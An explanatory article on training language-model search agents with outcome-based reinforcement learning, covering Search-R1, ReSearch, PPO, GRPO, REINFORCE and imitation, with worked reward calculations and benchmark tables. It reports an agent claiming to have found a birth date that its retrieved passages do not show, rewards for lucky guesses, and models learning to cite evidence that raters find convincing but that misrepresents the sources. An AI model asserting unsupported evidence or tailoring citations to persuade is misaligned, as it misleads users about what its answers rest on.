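# Training language models to search and use evidence with outcome rewards

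## What a search agent trained on final answers is

A search agent is a language model that writes search queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or give an answer. Since early 2025, many research groups have trained such agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the score depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer, not on the queries, the documents, or how the model used them. Most of the controlled studies use open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so they are much smaller in scale than the commercial "deep research" products that search the live web and write long reports.

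### From one retrieval to many searches

Without a search engine, a language model answers from parametric memory, meaning the knowledge that training left in its weights. This memory stops at a certain date and has plenty of holes. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, print an example from a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to reason without searching. The question was where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The model wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. (The singer is Britney Spears, born in McComb, Mississippi.)

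The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program sends the user's question to a search engine and pastes the best-matching passages into the model's input, and the model answers once. This is enough for many questions. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system that retrieves once cannot refine its query, and that an irrelevant passage can lead to a worse answer. In the Curious example, a search for the whole question will probably return pages about the perfume, and nobody can look up Spears's birthplace before learning that Spears is the singer. Questions that need facts from two or more documents are called multi-hop questions.

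The alternative is to treat search as a tool that the model calls. The model writes a query in the middle of its text, a surrounding program runs the search and appends the results, and the model continues writing with the results in view. Developers can get this behaviour by prompting or by supervised imitation, which trains a model to reproduce example trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its reasoning, queries, retrieved text and answer. Lin and colleagues object that hand-written prompts don't adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Imitation adapts better, but Jin and colleagues note that it needs large numbers of good trajectories, which are hard to obtain.

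### Why a search step blocks ordinary training

Ideally, we would skip the examples and train the model directly on whether its answers are right. This is difficult because ordinary neural network training traces the error in the output back through every operation that led to it, to find how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. Each of these operations must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in its input produces a measurable small change in its output.

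Some retrieval systems do meet this condition. REALM and the original RAG model, both from 2020, represent the query and each passage as lists of numbers and set

$$p(\text{passage} \mid \text{query}) \propto \exp\big(\text{embed}(\text{passage}) \cdot \text{embed}(\text{query})\big).$$

Small changes to the numbers that represent the query change the retrieval probabilities smoothly, so the error in the answer can be used to train the retriever. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) notes that this kind of retrieval is fast to optimise but can't use an ordinary search engine. A query to Bing is a string of words, and replacing one word may change the results completely or not at all, so there is no gradient to train on.

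Reinforcement learning needs no slope through the search engine. Call the model being trained the policy, and think of it as a rule $\pi_\theta$ that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. A rollout is one trajectory sampled from the policy during training. The probability of a rollout is a product of two sorts of factor, the probabilities the policy gave to its own tokens and the probabilities of the search engine's responses. Only the policy's factors depend on the weights $\theta$, so the engine drops out of the gradient:

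$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{text so far})\Big].$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the reward for trajectory $\tau$, and the sum runs over the tokens $y_t$ that the model wrote. The method samples some attempts, scores them, and makes the model's own text more likely where the score was good. Any search engine can be used.

This also makes the training data easier to produce, because no one has to write out how a good search would go. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, say the data needs only a question, a reference answer and a reliable way to compare the model's answer with the reference.

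An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer. The most common is exact match (EM), which is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer after normalisation (usually lowercasing and removing punctuation and articles) and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi" and the agent answers "McComb", exact match is 0. For token F1, precision is 1 because all of the answer's words appear in the reference, and recall is ½ because half of the reference's words appear in the answer, so the score is 2 × (1 × ½) / (1 + ½), or about 0.67. A step reward scores an intermediate action, such as a query that finds new evidence. Search-R1 uses only exact match as its reward.

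### One question from start to finish

Jin and colleagues print several trajectories from a version of Search-R1 built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. In one, the model has to answer a question about two figures in American baseball, "Who is older, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II?" The answer requires one fact about each man, and the search starts badly.

The prompt sets out four kinds of block, each with an opening and a closing tag.

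| Block | Who writes it | What it contains | Does the reward depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | The model | Reasoning about what to do next | No |
| Search | The model | A query | No |
| Information | The search engine | Retrieved passages | No |
| Answer | The model | The final answer | Yes |

In its first think block, the model writes that it has to find the two men's ages. Its first query is just their names joined by "or". The search engine returns a passage about Hoyer's time as a college baseball player and his early jobs, with no birth date and nothing about Henry. The model writes that it has found out that Jed Hoyer is a person. It then searches for Henry by name and gets a passage with his birth date, September 13, 1949. When it searches for Hoyer's birth year, the search engine returns the same college baseball passage as before. In the next think block, the model nevertheless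 writes that it has found Hoyer's date of birth, December 7, 1973. It compares the years and answers "John William Henry II".

The final answer matches the reference answer exactly, so the reward is 1. If that is higher than the expected reward for this question, the update will generally make all of the model's own text in the rollout more likely, including the vague first query and the unsupported birth date. The outcome reward doesn't separate the useful steps from the rest, so training has to rely on averages over many rollouts, in which good queries lead to right answers more often than bad ones do.

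### Correct, supported and relied upon

One might want three things from the agent's final answer. It should be correct, which in these studies means that it matches the reference answer. The retrieved documents should support it, so that a reader with only those documents could conclude that it is true. And the model should have relied on the documents, meaning that they are the reason it gave this answer rather than another.

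*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering model from DeepMind that quotes its sources. Human raters marked an answer as supported only if the quoted evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The paper warns that a supported claim can still be false, because documents can be wrong or misleading. It also warns that the training makes the answer agree with the evidence but doesn't guarantee that the model made the claim because of that evidence.

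The baseball answer is correct, and the retrieved documents support it, though the model never wrote down the reasoning that connects them. The documents give Henry's birth date, but the passages as printed don't include Hoyer's. However, the college baseball passage puts Hoyer on a collegiate league roster in the summer of 1995, when Henry was 45, so a careful reader could work out that Henry is older.

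It is harder to tell whether the model relied on what it retrieved. Jin and colleagues print only one truncated passage per search, but their system retrieves three by default, so Hoyer's birth date may have been in the text they left out. If it wasn't, the model either recalled the date or made it up, and half of its comparison rested on something other than the search. Even if the date were visible in the printed text, a model that already knew Hoyer's age might have given the same answer whatever the passage contained. Testing for reliance requires an intervention, such as changing the document and checking whether the answer changes too.

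In a hypothetical variation, the model stops after its first search, with one passage about Hoyer and nothing on Henry, and still answers "John William Henry II". The answer is correct, but no retrieved document supports the comparison. The model might have remembered the two men's ages or guessed, and a guess between two candidates is right about half the time. The reward is 1, the same as for a trajectory that found both birth dates.

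Something close to this happens in another printed trajectory. The question is which award the expansion of the magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?" was a finalist for. Three searches return the article's Wikipedia page, and none of the printed passages mentions an award. The model answers "National Magazine Award". The reference answer is the Pulitzer Prize, so the guess scores 0. A lucky guess on the same evidence would have scored 1, and training would have reinforced it.

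An answer can also earn no reward even though the retrieved evidence supports it. Asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the model retrieved a passage describing the band's "self-titled debut studio album", also known as "The Blue Album", and answered "Weezer". The passage supports this answer, and the model's reasoning repeats the passage closely enough that the model probably relied on it. The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so exact match gives 0. Token F1 would also give 0 because the two strings share no words.

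### The usual test questions

Papers in this literature often use the same seven sets of short-answer questions. Questions in three of the sets mostly need a single fact: Natural Questions (NQ), drawn from real Google queries; TriviaQA, from trivia quizzes; and PopQA, about people and things from the famous to the obscure. The other four, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and the small, hand-written Bamboogle, consist of multi-hop questions. Jin and colleagues train on questions from NQ and HotpotQA and use the other five sets only for testing. Their search engine covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

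A correct answer reveals much more about searching on some of these sets than on others. Before this training and without a search engine, Qwen2.5-7B already matched the reference answer on about 41% of TriviaQA questions in Jin and colleagues' tests, but on only 3% of MuSiQue questions. Li and colleagues recommend training questions that a model can't answer from parametric memory alone, which would exclude a good part of TriviaQA.

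### From human judges to automatic scoring

Early systems that trained a model to search relied on people to judge the answers. In December 2021, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote. They collected around 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and around 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two answers, then trained a reward model on the comparisons to score new answers. Reinforcement learning against this reward model helped only a little. People preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to its imitation-only counterpart 58% of the time. Sampling 64 answers from the imitation-only model and keeping the one the reward model scored highest achieved 68%.

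GopherCite followed in March 2022. Menick and colleagues passed the user's question to Google Search unchanged, so their model made no decisions about searching. It learned from human preferences to attach a verbatim quotation to its answer.

In both projects the raters saw the evidence next to the answer, so the reward depended on the evidence as well as the answer. This procedure was expensive, and Nakano and colleagues pointed out that it encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly.

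Rewarding search by the final answer also has a precedent. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, a 2023 system that trained a query writer by reinforcement learning and rewarded it only when the retrieved documents led a language model to a correct answer. But it wrote its queries in one pass, so it couldn't adjust them based on the results.

Work on mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer, led to the current search agents. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, this model skipped supervised training on examples and learned from rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and tended to mix languages, so training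 for the full R1 model began with several thousand example conversations and continued with further rounds of supervised training and reinforcement learning.

Search agents trained the same way appeared within about two months. In March 2025, Jin and colleagues presented Search-R1 as an extension of the R1-Zero approach to a model with a search engine. *R1-Searcher* (2025), from the same month, also had no imitation stage. It split its reinforcement learning into two stages, both with outcome-based rewards. ReSearch came out in March as well. DeepResearcher followed in April and trained on live web search instead of a stored copy of Wikipedia.

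## Setting up the training loop

Most later studies of search agents reuse or modify the training procedure of Search-R1. Each training step runs a batch of rollouts and then updates the model's weights. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 for 500 steps, with a batch size of 512, on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

### How a rollout works

The prompt sets out the think, search and answer blocks described earlier. It tells the model to reason whenever it gets new information and to answer without a detailed explanation. Jin and colleagues left out advice on how to search or when to double-check, to see which behaviors training alone would produce.

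A program then runs this loop:

1. The model writes until it produces a closing search tag, a closing answer tag or an end-of-text marker. This counts as one action.
2. If the new text contains a search block, the program extracts the query, retrieves three passages and appends them in an information block.
3. If it contains an answer block, the rollout ends and the program scores the answer.
4. If it contains neither, the program appends the sentence "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."
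5. The model continues from the longer text, up to a budget of four actions.

Answers and invalid actions also count toward the budget. Under the published algorithm, a model that searches four times has no action left for an answer and scores 0, so the practical limit is three searches, even though the prompt allows unlimited searches.

The retry sentence gives the model another chance after an error such as a malformed tag. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang et al., 2026) tested a similar idea on a web-searching agent at the company Pokee AI. Each attempt originally ended at the first error. Returning an error message and letting the agent continue raised its average accuracy at test time from 69.9% to 71.1%. Doing the same during training made no meaningful difference.

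The wording of the prompt seems to matter somewhat more. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, removed the instruction to reason in think blocks and told the model to search or answer directly. Average exact match rose from 0.403 to 0.422 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.289 to 0.297 for Qwen2.5-3B. With the original prompt, training eventually collapsed as the model produced more and more think tags. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of tags correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with roughly zero in a stable run. Xu and colleagues suspect that the algorithm reinforced the tags even though they hadn't contributed to the reward. They also found that longer reasoning goes with lower accuracy, but this is weak evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because harder questions presumably lead to more reasoning.

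### The objective and its two update rules

Search-R1 maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x;\mathcal{R})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x;\mathcal{R})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the rollout, $\mathcal{R}$ is the search engine, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the policy's output distribution differs from the starting model's, and is zero when they are identical. Penalizing it discourages the policy from earning reward with text that the starting model would almost never write. Jin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, so the policy can move quite far before the penalty outweighs the reward for a correct answer.

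PPO and GRPO both pursue this objective in small steps. For each token $y_t$ that the model wrote, they maximise

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{text so far})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \text{text so far})}.$$

$A_t$ is the advantage, or how much better the rollout did than expected, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the rollout. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token had probability 0.10 under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a positive advantage pushes that probability up until it reaches 0.12, and a negative advantage pushes it down until it reaches 0.08. This limits how much the model can change in response to one batch.

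The two algorithms estimate the expected reward differently. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Under Search-R1's settings, and ignoring the KL penalty, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that point. Suppose the value model predicts 0.3 before a useful query and 0.8 after the results arrive, and the final answer is correct, which earns a reward of 1. The first token of the query gets an advantage of 0.7, and the first token after the results gets 0.2. PPO can therefore give different credit to different parts of a rollout, but the first token of a useless query at the same point would also get 0.7 if the final answer were correct.

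GRPO has no value model. It samples several rollouts for the same question and compares them with each other. Search-R1 uses groups of five, and so does Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, where the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

### A worked GRPO example

Suppose the model makes five attempts at the earlier question of whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older, and the first two attempts get it right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.4, and their standard deviation is

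$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.6)^2 + 3(0.4)^2}{5}} = \sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.49.$$

Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.6 / 0.49, or about +1.22, and each wrong one has −0.4 / 0.49, or about −0.82. (Software that divides by four instead of five when computing the standard deviation gets 0.55, and advantages of +1.10 and −0.73.)

GRPO then applies this same number to every token the model wrote in the rollout. If the first attempt is the trajectory described earlier, its vague opening query and possibly invented birth date get +1.22, the same as the query that found Henry's date of birth. If the third attempt finds both birth dates but compares them wrongly, its two good queries get −0.82.

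Some of this averages out over the group. The five advantages sum to zero, so if the same useless query appears in all five rollouts, the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely roughly cancel. They don't cancel exactly because GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout, which gives tokens in longer rollouts less weight. As a result, training on final answers has little effect on how often the model makes a redundant search that does no harm.

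The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because all of the advantages are zero. This is common with hard questions. If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, all five attempts fail in about 59% of groups (0.9⁵). Wan and colleagues sampled 256 rollouts per question in advance and kept only the questions that their model answered correctly 2.5% to 50% of the time for their easier sources and 2.5% to 10% of the time for a harder one. This filtering and the removal of faulty questions cut the training set from 24,000 questions to 5,512, and the agent trained on the smaller set did better.

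### Leaving the search results out of the loss

A rollout mixes the model's text with text from the search engine, and an ordinary implementation would train on both. Search-R1 prevents this with an indicator $I(y_t)$, which is 1 if the model wrote token $y_t$ and 0 if the token came from a retrieved passage. The objective for a rollout becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_t I(y_t)\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

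The retrieved passages stay in the model's input, so they still influence everything it writes afterwards. They just don't count as behaviour to reinforce. This agrees with the gradient from the previous section, which sums only over the tokens that the model wrote. Without the mask, a correct rollout would train the model to write the Wikipedia passages it had retrieved, and a wrong rollout would train it to avoid them, however relevant they were. The passages could also swamp the rest, since a query may be ten tokens long and Search-R1 allows up to 500 tokens of retrieved text. (The retry sentence is neither the model's text nor a retrieved passage, so the definition of $I$ doesn't cover it. By the same reasoning it should have a 0.)

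Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using PPO, with and without masking the search results. Average exact match was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, and on the multi-hop MuSiQue questions the score fell from 0.196 to 0.108 without the mask. For Qwen2.5-3B, the averages were 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without it. The smaller model did slightly better without the mask on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, but its scores there were very low either way, and the Bamboogle difference was two questions out of 125. Chen and colleagues also mask the search results.

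### How much the training improves accuracy

The table gives average exact match over the seven question sets, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the corpus. The retriever is E5, which, like REALM, compares queries and passages as lists of numbers. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions.

| Method in Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
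|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.227 |
| One-shot retrieval | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, from base | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.265 | 0.348 | not reported |
| Search-R1 with PPO, from base | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |
| Search-R1 with PPO, from instruct | 0.325 | 0.385 | 0.433 |

Rejection sampling here means training the model to imitate its own successful searches. Search-R1 outperforms the same kind of training without a search engine at all three model sizes, so the gain doesn't come only from practice at answering short questions.

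Jin and colleagues have reported the 7B model's improvement as both 41% and 24%, almost certainly because they used different baselines. The model's score of 0.431 is about 42% higher than one-shot retrieval's 0.304 and 24% higher than rejection sampling's 0.348. The 3B results support this explanation. The reported gain is 20% both times, which matches the 3B model's 0.325 against one-shot retrieval's 0.270, and one-shot retrieval is the strongest 3B baseline whether or not rejection sampling is included.

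Even 24% probably overstates what reinforcement learning adds, because the rejection-sampling trajectories came from instruct models, whereas the agent that scored 0.431 started from the base model. Starting from the instruct model, Search-R1 scores 0.385, which is 11% above rejection sampling. The 0.431 score has also been hard to reproduce. Xu and colleagues copied the pipeline, dataset and retriever and got 0.403.

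ReSearch found similar gains with a different training setup. Chen and colleagues trained only on the 19,938 MuSiQue training questions, used GRPO, retrieved five passages per query, and gave partial credit for answers that shared words with the correct one. Starting from the 7B base model, their agent had an exact match of 40.6% on HotpotQA, compared with 34.4% for their best untrained baseline on that set and 43.3% for Search-R1. The same three scores were 44.7%, 27.9% and 38.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA; 21.7%, 8.7% and 19.6% on MuSiQue; and 43.2%, 24.8% and 43.2% on Bamboogle. Even their largest agents, with 32 billion parameters, reached only 26.4% on MuSiQue.

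### Fixed, live and simulated search

Search-R1 and ReSearch both train against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia stored on the researchers' own hardware. Once the index exists, an extra search takes only computing time, which matters because training involves so many searches. Search-R1's PPO run has about 256,000 rollouts (500 steps of 512), and ReSearch's two passes over its questions have about 200,000. The same query also returns the same passages each time, which makes experiments easier to repeat. But the agent sees only short encyclopedia passages, with no spam or failed page loads and nothing about events after 2018.

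DeepResearcher trains on the live web instead. Each search calls an outside service, which may charge fees or limit the number of requests, and the results can change between runs. In return, the agent encounters outdated pages, conflicting claims and irrelevant results during training. A live-web agent may also rely on another model to read the pages. Wan and colleagues built an agent that gets links and snippets from Google through one service and fetches pages through another. A small Gemini model then reads each page and returns a brief answer to the agent's query, so that model's errors become part of the evidence.

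ZeroSearch, another 2025 system, trains its agent without a search engine. A second language model writes the passages that a search engine might return. This replaces search fees with the cost of running another model, and it lets developers control the quality of the results. The simulated passages can contain only information that the second model has learned or fabricated, so the agent may learn from documents that are fluent but false.

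Wan and colleagues compared published 7B agents on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks, with a language model judging the answers. ZeroSearch averaged 18.8% and Search-R1 50.9%, while DeepResearcher and two other agents trained on the live web averaged 56.6%, 57.6% and 66.8%. They take this as evidence that training on the live web substantially improves performance, but the comparison is a weak test because the agents also differ in their training questions, algorithms and length of training.

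DeepResearcher trained for 34 steps, while the agent that Wan's team built trained for 320. Search-R1 scored 6 points below DeepResearcher and 32 above ZeroSearch, so whether the web was live isn't the only thing that affects the scores.

### Better and worse retrievers

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, a follow-up to Search-R1. They changed only the retriever, keeping the model (Qwen2.5-7B base), the algorithm (PPO) and the 2018 Wikipedia corpus the same. They tested each trained model with the retriever used to train it.

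With random passages in place of search results, the agent soon stopped searching and reached an average exact match of 0.241. With BM25, an older method that matches words, it learned to search more and more often, apparently to make up for weak results, and reached 0.352. With E5, it reached 0.379 using a fast approximate index and 0.430 using an exact index, where it made a moderate number of searches. But BM25 beat the approximate version of E5 on two question sets, HotpotQA (0.404 to 0.372) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.370 to 0.287).

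In the original Search-R1 experiments, retrieving more passages per query didn't always help. Jin and colleagues got average scores of 0.375 with one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. They suggest that one passage misses too much relevant information, while five include enough irrelevant text to discourage the model from relying on what it retrieves.

An agent can also switch to a better search engine after training. When the follow-up team gave Google to the agent trained with exact E5, its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.0% on Bamboogle and from 26.5% to 60.3% on a sample of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy hardly changed on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (28.8% to 29.3%). An agent trained on a fixed corpus can therefore get some of the benefit of the live web without training on it.

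### Which model to start from

In their follow-up, Jin and colleagues found that a model already trained to reason made a worse search agent than a general model. They compared the Qwen2.5-7B base model with a 7B model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, adding a small reward for correct formatting in both cases. With PPO, the general model scored 0.434 and the reasoning model 0.344. With GRPO, the general model scored 0.420, while the reasoning model scored 0.100 because its training collapsed. The reasoning model rarely produced a valid search early on, so it had few successful searches to learn from. The comparison covered only one pair of models, and a reasoning model that follows instructions better might not have the same problem.

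The evidence is mixed on whether to start from a base or an instruct model. Instruct models start with higher rewards and learn faster, but in Search-R1's PPO runs the base model finished ahead at 7B and 14B and behind at 3B. Chen and colleagues got better results from the instruct model in most of their comparisons. Larger models do better in both projects, though the follow-up study found diminishing returns on Bamboogle between 3B and 32B.

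### PPO, GRPO or REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the older and simpler algorithm behind PPO and GRPO. Its textbook form is the gradient formula from the previous section, with no value model and no comparison group. With an exact-match reward, correct rollouts get a weight of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the model learns only from its successes. Xu and colleagues compared all three algorithms using their shorter prompt and an exact-match reward. The table lists their averages next to Search-R1's.

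| Study and starting model | REINFORCE | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 7B base | 0.410 | 0.431 | 0.350 |
| Jin and colleagues, 7B instruct | not reported | 0.385 | 0.396 |
| Jin and colleagues, 3B base | not reported | 0.303 | 0.312 |
| Jin and colleagues, 3B instruct | not reported | 0.325 | 0.336 |
| Xu and colleagues, 7B | 0.437 | 0.422 | 0.433 |
| Xu and colleagues, 3B | 0.328 | 0.297 | 0.315 |

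The REINFORCE figure for Search-R1 comes from a run of GRPO with a group size of one, which Jin and colleagues treat as equivalent.

Both teams found GRPO the least stable. In Search-R1 it learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed in longer runs, so the researchers evaluated the last good checkpoint. Even so, GRPO finished ahead of PPO in five of the six rows. On the 7B base model, PPO scored 8 points higher and produced Search-R1's headline result. Most of the other gaps are between 1 and 2 points, too small to support a firm ranking given that Xu's team missed the original Search-R1 score by 2.8 points.

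The difference in search behaviour is larger. On the 7B model, Xu's team counted an average of 1.35 searches per question with REINFORCE, 1.44 with GRPO and 1.97 with PPO. The PPO agent searched about twice even on single-fact questions, where the other two searched about once. Xu's team attributes this to PPO's value model. They think it is hard to fit when the only reward comes at the end, so it fails to discourage redundant searches, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The 3B agents searched once per question under all three algorithms.

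Wan and colleagues also prefer a relative of REINFORCE, called RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward. For the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, a correct rollout gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. In three runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the live web, RLOO outperformed GRPO. Wan's team suspects the main reason is that RLOO draws new rollouts before every update, while GRPO makes several updates from the same batch, so its later updates use rollouts from an outdated policy. In support of this, removing GRPO's adjustments for standard deviation and rollout length made no clear difference. Running GRPO with a single update per batch would test the explanation more directly.

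## Choosing between imitation and reinforcement learning

Search-R1 and ReSearch start reinforcement learning from a general-purpose model, without first training it on examples of good searches. Developers can also train the model only to imitate recorded searches, or begin with imitation and continue with reinforcement learning. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares nine recent research agents, including its own. Six used both offline training, on trajectories collected in advance, and online reinforcement learning, in which the model runs new searches as it trains. Two used only offline training, and one used only online reinforcement learning.

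### What each method can teach

Imitation minimises

$$-\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{text so far}),$$

where $y_t$ is a token in a recorded trajectory, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that the model should learn to write and 0 for the rest, such as search results. This makes the recorded text more likely however unlikely the model found it before. Imitation can therefore teach the model to do things it would almost never try by itself. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already samples at least occasionally.

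The difference is most important for long searches. Suppose a question takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right 80% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt. The model then succeeds in 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of its attempts. With eight attempts per question, only about 9% of groups contain a success, and GRPO learns nothing from the other 91%. If imitation raises the figure for each step to 90%, the model succeeds in 12% of attempts, and about 65% of groups contain a success. (Real searches are more forgiving, because an agent can recover from a bad query.)

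One weakness of imitation is that the model trains only on situations the teacher encountered. If the model writes a worse query than the teacher would have and gets back irrelevant results, the recorded trajectories may contain no example of what to do next.

The teacher may also have memorized facts that the student hasn't. In the baseball example, the Search-R1 agent wrote that it had found Jed Hoyer's birth date, although the printed passages don't include it. A large teacher model could do the same and reliably supply the correct date from memory. A student trained on that trajectory would learn to state a birth date at that point, even if it hasn't memorized the correct one.

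Reinforcement learning tests the model's own behaviour, so it can expose faults that the example trajectories don't show. *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter agent trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The Huawei team had removed repetitive trajectories from the imitation data, but many of the agent's rollouts during reinforcement learning still reached their length limit because it kept making similar searches that found little. The team added a penalty for redundant and unproductive tool use.

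### What the Search-R1 baselines compare

Jin and colleagues report average exact match of 0.207 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.348 for rejection sampling and 0.431 for PPO, all with Qwen2.5-7B. The supervised baseline was almost certainly trained on examples without searches, so PPO's score being twice as high does not show that reinforcement learning is twice as good as imitation.

In its list of baselines, the paper says that rejection sampling uses a search engine and that one of the reinforcement learning baselines does not, but it doesn't specify either way for supervised fine-tuning. *StepSearch* (2025), a later paper on the same kind of agent, describes a similar baseline as supervised fine-tuning "without a search engine".

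The scores also look like those of a model answering from memory. Jin and colleagues trained on questions from NQ and HotpotQA. Compared with the untrained model answering directly, supervised fine-tuning raised exact match from 0.134 to 0.318 on NQ and from 0.183 to 0.217 on HotpotQA. Outside the training data, it lowered exact match from 0.408 to 0.354 on TriviaQA and from 0.140 to 0.121 on PopQA. The untrained model scored 0.392 on PopQA when a program gave it three retrieved passages, so it would be very surprising if the fine-tuned model had learned to search and still scored less than a third as much.

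| Method, Qwen2.5-7B | Uses a search engine | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Almost certainly not | 0.207 |
| Reinforcement learning without search, from base | No | 0.276 |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | 0.348 |
| Search-R1 with PPO, from instruct | Yes | 0.385 |
| Search-R1 with PPO, from base | Yes | 0.431 |

The gap between 0.207 and 0.431 therefore comes mostly from having a search engine. A fairer comparison for supervised fine-tuning is reinforcement learning that also had no search, which scored about 7 points higher. With Qwen2.5-14B, it scored about 11 points higher (0.357 against 0.250). This is some evidence for reinforcement learning, but if the supervised model was trained to copy bare answers, it also got no practice at reasoning before answering.

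Rejection sampling is the only baseline that tests whether a model can learn to search by imitation. Its trajectories came from instruct models, so the fairest comparison is with PPO starting from the instruct model, which scored 3.7 points higher at 7B and 6 points higher at 3B.

### Why rejection sampling is close to reinforcement learning

With an exact-match reward, rejection sampling follows the gradient

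$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{text so far})\Big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At the first update, when the trained model is still identical to $\pi_0$, this is exactly the REINFORCE gradient.

After the first update, REINFORCE collects new rollouts from the updated model, while rejection sampling continues to train on the starting model's successes. If the starting model never answers a question correctly, that question contributes nothing to rejection sampling. With REINFORCE, the model may improve on easier questions until it answers the harder one correctly.

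Unlike rejection sampling, PPO and GRPO also make the text of failed attempts less likely. This probably explains little of the gap in scores, because REINFORCE, like rejection sampling, learns only from successes under this reward, yet it scored 0.410 in Search-R1's experiments. Fresh attempts, or just more of them, seem like a better explanation. But the 0.410 run started from the base model, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

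"Rejection sampling" can also mean training a model on a stronger model's successful trajectories instead of its own. *VSearcher* (2026), which trained a search agent that handles images as well as text, sampled trajectories from Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking with up to 30 tool calls each. It kept 1,301 whose final answers a language model judged correct, and trained its own model on those before starting reinforcement learning. A student can learn new search strategies from a stronger teacher this way, which it can't do from its own successes. Search-R1's 0.348 is therefore little evidence of how well this kind of imitation would work.

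### How recent recipes make imitation data

*Iris* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two open agents that answer questions requiring long searches of the live web. Like Huawei's agent, both agents learn from a stronger model's trajectories before reinforcement learning.

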